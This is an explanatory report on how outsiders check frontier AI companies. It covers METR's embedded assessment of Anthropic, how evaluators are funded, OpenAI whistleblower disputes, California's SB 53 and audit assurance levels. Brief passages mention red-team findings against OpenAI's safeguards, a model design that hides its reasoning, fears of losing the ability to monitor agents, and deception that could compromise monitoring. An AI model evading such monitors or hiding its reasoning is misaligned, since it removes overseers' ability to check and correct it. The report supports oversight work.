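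The interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

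Inside access also let METR compare employees' impressions with other evidence. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around twelve times as productive on average as they would be without AI. From those reports alone, METR might have concluded that progress was far more than twice as fast. Employees may overestimate the help they get, or a large gain on their own tasks may speed up the company's overall progress much less.

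Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its overall conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

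McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is serious, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage. It would apply to nearly any evidence about why AI research is speeding up, so the public may have to take the most important facts on trust.

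For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. The October terms allow it to redact only narrow categories of information, and how much difference that makes will be clear from METR's first report under them. If Anthropic treats its training methods as part of its model architecture, reports under the new terms may differ little from this one.

METR also used its access to challenge one of Anthropic's threshold decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

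The public learned even less from OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Apollo's right to explain its redactions clearly improves on those terms.

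### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic says in its October announcement that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test fairly well. It took no payment for its November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

Accenture's independence is harder to assess. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has reasons beyond the evaluation fees to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

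Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, or an average of $200 million a year. That is almost three times the $71 million in funding commitments that METR reported in August. Not all of Anthropic's billion will go to Accenture in fees, but a company could easily build up an evaluator it pays much faster than donors can build up one that takes no company money.

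Critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* compare the risk with conflicts of interest in accounting, where companies pay the firms that audit them. They think only government regulation would solve it.

Evaluators funded by donations still depend on the companies in other ways. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and an embedded evaluator needs the company's cooperation every day. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lasts four months, and renewing it will require OpenAI's consent. Apollo may hesitate to publish a harsh report if it hopes to stay, even if OpenAI never mentions renewal.

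Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where supervisors station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is apt in that both kinds of examiner learn from seeing how an institution works day to day. But bank examiners answer to a regulator, and the bank can't select or remove them.

### Whether six people can cover a company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with risk reviews, training documents and incident reports, and to miss things as a result, though he would still rather have the six evaluators than not. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more enthusiastic about the arrangement and hopes it will become standard.

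METR's November assessment gives a rough idea of their capacity. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, and spent most of that time on a single question. At that rate, six people working 48 weeks a year could answer about ten questions of similar difficulty. Apollo's six people will have about 100 person-weeks over four months, or 25 for each of the four claims, if they all work full time.

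Ten thorough investigations a year would be far more than anyone outside these companies has managed before, and could cover the most worrying parts of a risk report. METR still couldn't say that the company had kept all its commitments, because six people can't watch every training run, deployment and decision. A small team can achieve more if the evaluator chooses what to inspect without telling the company in advance, so it matters who sets the questions.

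### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best-known experiment on auditors' independence took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to submit annual environmental audits by auditors they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

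The researchers studied 473 plants for two years and randomly placed about half of them under new rules. For these plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians revisited a random sample of the plants and measured the pollution again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

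Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the differences between plants. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters.

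The experiment shows that auditors can be badly compromised when the firms they audit choose and pay them, and that changing auditors' incentives can improve both the audits and the firms' behaviour. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from central payment. A pooled fund for AI evaluators that still let companies choose among them would include central payment but not random assignment.

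Repeat measurements are also harder to arrange for AI. A technician can measure a chimney's smoke again, but nobody can check an evaluator's estimate of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe by measuring that chance. Someone could still recheck simpler facts, such as whether monitoring covered every internal deployment.

Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random among hundreds of plants, but there are only a few frontier AI companies and few organisations that can assess them. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Random assignment might also give a biological weapons review to a group with no biologists, unless the administrator first sorted evaluators by expertise.

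The plants also had a regulator that could punish them or shut them down, so an honest audit could have serious consequences for a polluter. An embedded evaluator's report puts pressure on a company mainly through publicity. Central funding could make evaluators more willing to report a problem, but it wouldn't oblige the company to fix it.

The 80% figure can't be applied to AI, because the auditors in Gujarat often reported false numbers, while METR has published criticism of Anthropic and found fault with OpenAI's monitoring. The comparison applies most directly to Accenture, which Anthropic both chose and pays. For METR and Apollo, the incentive comparable to the plant's fee is being allowed to return for future evaluations.

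## What employees and internal documents reveal

An embedded evaluator hears only what employees are willing and allowed to say. Several employees have also spoken up on their own, describing decisions that never appeared in a system card, such as how much computing power a safety team received. Most of this testimony so far has come from OpenAI employees.

### OpenAI's departure agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they criticised it. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. In a passage quoted by Willison, she wrote that it banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement or broke it could lose all their vested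 equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Most people would find that hard to give up, so the lack of public complaints from former staff before May 2024 is poor evidence that they had none.

Sam Altman apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published leaked company documents that, according to Gizmodo, he and other senior executives had signed. His signature made his explanation much harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause on equity. Former employees could describe the pressure to sign, but they needed the documents to show who had approved the terms.

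OpenAI backed down within about a week of Vox's first article. On 23 May it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", according to NBC Los Angeles. In a statement quoted by Quartz, it also promised to drop the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from existing bans "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore describes the release as covering a majority of past employees. Senior people are more likely to negotiate mutual clauses, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed former employees quiet.

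### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), that the companies know far more about the dangers of their models than they are required to tell governments or the public. They wrote that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal conduct.

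The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risk, or punish it by taking away vested equity;
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let employees discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

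The last request was the most controversial because it would let an employee decide to make a secret public. The signatories limited it by agreeing that employees should first use their company's anonymous channel, if an adequate one existed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, which suggests they didn't think the company's policy change in May had made it safe to speak.

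Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the whistleblowers for offering few details. In an interview with the *New York Times*, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, and they probably do explain much of it. OpenAI had lifted its ban on criticism for most former staff, but a former employee who says a test was inadequate usually has to reveal something confidential about it to be convincing.

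OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees, and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, The Decoder reports. The hotline met part of the second request, but the signatories had also wanted routes to regulators and an independent organisation. An employee with a complaint about Altman would have had little reason to trust a committee he sat on.

### The OpenAI Files and a promise of computing power

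In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project gathered evidence about OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety culture in *The OpenAI Files*. They drew on legal documents, news coverage and insider accounts, according to Nolan (2025), and called for reforms as OpenAI moved toward a more profit-driven structure. Much of this material was already public, so they mainly contributed by putting it in one place, where readers could look for patterns.

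A collection like this can make a claim look better supported than it is, because five articles may all rely on the same former employee. Readers also need to compare each claim with the promise that OpenAI supposedly broke.

In July 2023, OpenAI created a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said that it had been "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* contrasted this with a promise of 20% of the company's total computing power, which is more than OpenAI had originally promised.

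Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and 300,000 by the following May. The team was due 20,000 chips on the narrower reading and 60,000 on Transformer's. If the team had 15,000, it received either 75% or 25% of what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI could also argue that it had planned to provide more in later years. It shut the team down after ten months, before the four years were up, and said it was integrating the group's work across its research.

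Leike's statement is consistent with any of these figures. It is strong evidence that the team was short of chips, because he helped run the team and would have known when the company turned down its requests. But he gave no number, and he was leaving after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. An investigator would need monthly records of how OpenAI allocated its chips, the team's requests, and the replies. A statement from someone who managed the chips and had no quarrel with the leadership would be more useful than another complaint from the same team.

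### Where employees can take a concern

California's SB 53 now prohibits frontier developers from punishing some employees for reporting safety concerns, or using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

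The law covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

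The law would therefore protect an engineer who ran Heron's biology trials if she told the attorney general that the company was hiding the more alarming second trial. It would not protect a colleague in sales who saw the same results and reported them. It also would not protect the engineer if she told METR or a newspaper instead, because neither is on the law's list of recipients.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger, even if no other law required a response. The 2024 signatories wanted similar protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs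 Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Even a broad law may not help employees who can't prove why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell which account is true.

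OpenAI and Anthropic have published their whistleblowing policies, so employees can at least see what the companies promise before they report anything. Karl Koch, who co-wrote the article about Congress, founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps AI company insiders get independent advice. An employee who gets advice early may avoid breaking a confidentiality agreement unnecessarily, or may learn that the law doesn't protect the report they plan to make. The Government Accountability Project, which has long supported whistleblowers in other fields, endorses the federal bill.

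### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* traces the case to a September news article that OpenAI suspected was based on a leak. The article claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new design that made it more capable but hid more of its reasoning.

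The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, of being the source of the leak and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him. Greenblatt had worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and METR later hired him. He denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

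| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, so talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt |
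| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI said it had dismissed them for violating clear policies on sensitive information. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries an NPR report, the company added that all three had broken its policies more than once and that their conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it gave NPR, OpenAI wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it did not object to Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what she had done wrong.

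Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still reveal something the permission doesn't cover. OpenAI could have found a real breach and punished it more harshly because the people involved were outspoken. The messages might have settled the matter, and perhaps cleared Korbak, but some of them have disappeared. He calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone.

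Korbak's statement mixes what he was told with what he suspects. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that OpenAI told him in person that it fired him for communicating with METR. He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He may be right, but he has direct knowledge only of the conversation, not of the company's motives. Balesni later said that part of him hoped the cause was merely a badly run investigation.

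In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. He attributes this largely to OpenAI's record, but allows that the company may have had good reasons it couldn't legally or ethically share. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI has since referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing the details.

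On 8 October the three researchers published a letter urging OpenAI to bring in outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for employees who work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but the company's November agreements with evaluators included METR. The rules for Apollo Research are clear, but they limit its conversations to approved staff. No lawsuit over the dismissals was publicly known by the end of November.

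The effect on other employees is harder to observe. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. If he is right, METR and Apollo may get fewer honest answers and won't know what employees left out.

### Weighing an insider's account

The people who speak out are not typical of a company's staff. About 95% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter in November 2023 demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Transformer notes that Kokotajlo and Leike appear not to have signed, so their general opinion of OpenAI is weak evidence of what most of their colleagues thought. This matters less when a witness reports a specific event, since one honest eyewitness can be enough to establish what happened.

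The warnings about OpenAI's security show how an employee's account can gain support over time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the superalignment team, says he wrote a memo about poor security and shared it with the board after a serious incident. OpenAI reprimanded him and, in April 2024, dismissed him for allegedly leaking information. He says the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming paper he had shared with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz warned at the time in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner's account was only one side of the story.

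In November 2026, five anonymous people familiar with OpenAI's practices gave a similar account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. They said employees had been warning leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. A month before the article, federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

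The five accounts make Aschenbrenner's complaint about security more credible, though readers can't tell whether the sources are independent of him or of one another. The arrest shows that the threat from insiders was real, but a hidden microphone doesn't prove that the code was poorly protected. Neither the accounts nor the arrest establishes why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One of the anonymous sources said an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, more than two years after Aschenbrenner lost his job.

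## How policy institutes helped turn promises into law

The whistleblower protections in SB 53 are part of a wider law on safety frameworks. Policy institutes had spent years arguing for such rules. They had also argued for independent audits, which California legislators added to the bill in July 2025 and removed by September.

### What experts wanted in 2023

In spring 2023, a few months before Anthropic published its first framework, GovAI asked specialists what the leading AI companies should do to manage risk. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. GovAI invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55.4%) replied. They rated how strongly they agreed with 50 statements, and 98% agreed that companies should have third parties audit their models.

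The researchers chose the respondents for their expertise and availability, so the figure doesn't show what the whole field thought. Support was also high across the survey, averaging 85.2% per statement, and all but one of the 50 statements won a majority.

Employees of AI companies agreed most strongly with the statements, averaging 1.54 on a scale from -2 to 2, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 among academics. Audits therefore had support within the industry as well as among its critics. But the statements covered what companies should do, not whether a law should compel them to do it. Respondents agreed less strongly that companies should notify a government before releasing a model (0.9) than that they should undergo outside audits (1.8).

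Schuett and colleagues also thought such ideas become law in stages, as companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators turn the standards into law. They hoped their survey would help best practices emerge. California later followed part of this path, building its law on the frameworks that companies were already publishing without waiting for a formal standard.

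### A proposal for compliance reviews

In 2025 outsiders still had no reliable way to tell whether companies were following their frameworks. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues, including researchers from GovAI, SaferAI and METR, proposed that companies hire an independent reviewer to check. A compliance review, as they define it, covers only whether the company did what it had promised, and a separate adequacy review assesses whether the promises were good enough.

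They offered companies three versions of the idea, which a company could mix.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluator such as METR | A Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and system logs |
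| Method | Grade the framework as written | A short list of specific checks | A detailed list of specific checks |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | It carries on | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Frequency | No fixed schedule | Every year | Every year |

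Homewood and colleagues rated the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly for protecting secrets and for experience of compliance reviews, but poorly for knowledge of frontier AI. They rated evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research highly for AI expertise but poorly for compliance reviews, so they suggested pairing evaluators with the Big Four. Consulting firms such as Accenture scored low on both AI expertise and compliance reviews. In 2026, Anthropic nevertheless chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, though Accenture's specialist AI business leads that work.

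Vague promises are hard to check, so a reviewer may first need to break each one into specific controls. Suppose Heron's developer has promised to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. It could turn this into three controls: volunteers use a version of Heron that doesn't refuse requests, someone outside the product team sets the size of the trial in advance, and the company records every trial it starts. A reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. Checking the third could reveal a second trial the company hadn't disclosed. But the company, or a firm it hires, would usually write the controls and could leave that one out.

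Homewood and colleagues concede that reviews have drawbacks. Companies would pay fees, their managers, lawyers and engineers would have to spend time on the reviews, and smaller developers might not be able to afford them. Reviewers could also leak secrets, and the researchers cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer who wants to keep a client may be too generous, and a false pass could reassure people who ought to be worried. Employees may hold back if they fear retaliation or legal trouble. The proposed remedies, such as monitored document rooms and private interviews, come from other industries, and nobody had yet shown how well they would work at a frontier AI company.

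The public would learn very little from the minimalist version. A company could fail its review, release its next model on schedule and announce only that a review had taken place. Homewood and colleagues suggest this version as a manageable first step but acknowledge that it gives outsiders minimal assurance. The more ambitious version would have settled some of the disputes over individual releases, because the reviewer would have seen internal procedures and the public would have learned the result.

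### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

California's legislature had already tried to require audits. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers hire third-party auditors, created a state Board of Frontier Models, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

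Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that regulation should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then commissioned an expert group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

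In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues compared AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers hid what they knew about lung cancer. They argued that policymakers and outside experts should have access to what AI companies learn about their own models. They recommended a system for reporting incidents and suggested protecting employees who report dangers even when nobody has broken a law. They also considered third-party risk assessments essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

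Wiener had introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, weeks after the experts published their report, he added duties to publish safety policies and report incidents.

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, meaning they propose or promote it while a legislator carries it. A California Legislature analysis names Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the source of SB 53. All three campaign for legislation, and none is primarily a research institute like GovAI.

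The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) named Anthropic as the only frontier developer supporting SB 53 in the summary of its September analysis. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

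SB 53 applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must:

- publish a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, protections, internal use and the role of third parties, and comply with it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
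- summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
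- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework.

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group.

The law leaves companies to set their own thresholds, and it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. If someone stole a copy of Heron's weights and nobody had yet been physically harmed, the theft alone would not count.

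### What the legislature removed

In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a requirement for annual third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety policies. Homewood and colleagues had proposed much the same check, but as a voluntary measure. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. By September the requirement had been removed, along with several other provisions.

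| Provision | Earlier in 2025 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Disclosure about outside evaluators | Their access, their independence and any limits on what they could reveal | The extent of their involvement |
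| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always a critical safety incident | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |

The committee said these changes were made to address opponents' concerns. They kept the duty to disclose but removed most of the means of checking what companies disclose. The July text would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside evaluators from reporting certain dangers to the attorney general. The September analysis describes no such protection, so an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't rely on SB 53 the way some employees can.

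Some changes strengthened the bill. The July text required developers to "implement" their safety policies, while the final version also requires them to "comply with" their frameworks and forbids them to mislead anyone about whether they do. The Midas Project relied on this duty when it accused OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex. Legislators also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

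### How much an audit could establish

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 without an audit requirement. That same month, AVERI published *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed plan for such audits. The paper argues that an audit should cover the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and decision-making, because a safe model can still be dangerous in a badly run organisation. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusion.

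| Level | Length and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; internal records, staff interviews, some of a model's internal workings | Negligence; selective use of favourable results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
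| AAL-3 (high) | Years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

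An AAL-1 auditor would probably take the word of Heron's developer that it had run only one biology trial. An AAL-2 auditor might find the second trial in the testing logs, but only if they sampled the right records and nobody had tampered with them. An auditor would need the access that comes with AAL-3 or AAL-4 to rule out a determined cover-up.

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for all frontier developers, and consider it the highest level anyone had reached when they wrote. AAL-2 was their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which they thought achievable by mid-2026. METR's study of Anthropic later that year resembled AAL-2 in its length, interviews and use of internal data, but it didn't examine whether Anthropic was following its policies. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 with heavy investment, and AAL-4 late that year.

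They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, but the expense still looks like a weak reason for exempting large developers. An AAL-2 audit would cost the smallest company in SB 53's top category about as much as a single maximum fine. The shortage of qualified auditors, which led California's legislators to choose 2030, is a better reason for delay.

Some of the people who wrote the plan work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could end up doing the audits, so they may gain from it. But they also propose ways to control the auditors. One is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company would also have to fund the audit, a rule that the pollution experiment in Gujarat supports. In the meantime, governments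 could create demand for audits by requiring them of any company that wants to sell AI to the state.

### Other laws and proposals

Legislators elsewhere have faced the same choice between trusting companies' disclosures and having somebody check them.

| Measure | Type | Approach to outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California law | Companies explain how they use third parties; no compulsory audit |
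| RAISE Act | New York law | Companies publish and follow a framework; no independent verification |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act | Signatories give evaluators "appropriate" access |
| SB 315 | Illinois legislation | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 | California bill, as proposed in 2025 | Private bodies approved by the state certify developers, who gain some protection in lawsuits |
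| AB 1405 | California bill, as proposed in 2025 | AI auditors register with the state |

An early draft of New York's RAISE Act required audits, but Gallagher describes the enacted law, like California's, as leaving verification to the companies. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the act's audits as a reason to consider them for SB 53, but it linked to the early draft. New York also cut its maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

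The European code goes further than either state on evaluators' access, though Charnock and colleagues criticised its vagueness. Illinois comes closest to the audit clause that California abandoned, and its audits would begin two years earlier than California's would have. AB 1405's register could help a company or regulator find a suitable auditor, though the bill would not require anyone to commission an audit.

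Congress could override all the state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended legislation that would override them. Gallagher points out that the recommendations include no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards, so they would remove California's rules without replacing them.

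SB 53 lets California's emergency office designate federal rules that companies may follow instead, provided those rules are at least as strict. In a statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

### Who should write the rules

The Midas Project mainly objects that these laws enforce rules the companies wrote themselves. Gallagher identifies three gaps: the laws set few minimum standards for a framework, no independent party checks that a company has followed its framework, and nothing stops the company from weakening it. Under SB 53, a developer can drop a commitment and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. A company can also keep its most demanding promises out of the framework it uses to comply with the law, as Anthropic's separate compliance document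 shows.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes a more favourable view. As Gallagher summarises his argument, the fact that SB 53 prescribes so little is arguably a strength, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Ball would rather technologists took the lead.

Anthropic's experience partly supports Ball's argument. If California had written the company's autonomy tests into law in 2025, developers would have had to keep running them even after models outgrew most of them.

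Gallagher concedes that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, as Ball argues, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either. They therefore disagree more about who should be allowed to change the rules than about whether the rules need to be flexible.

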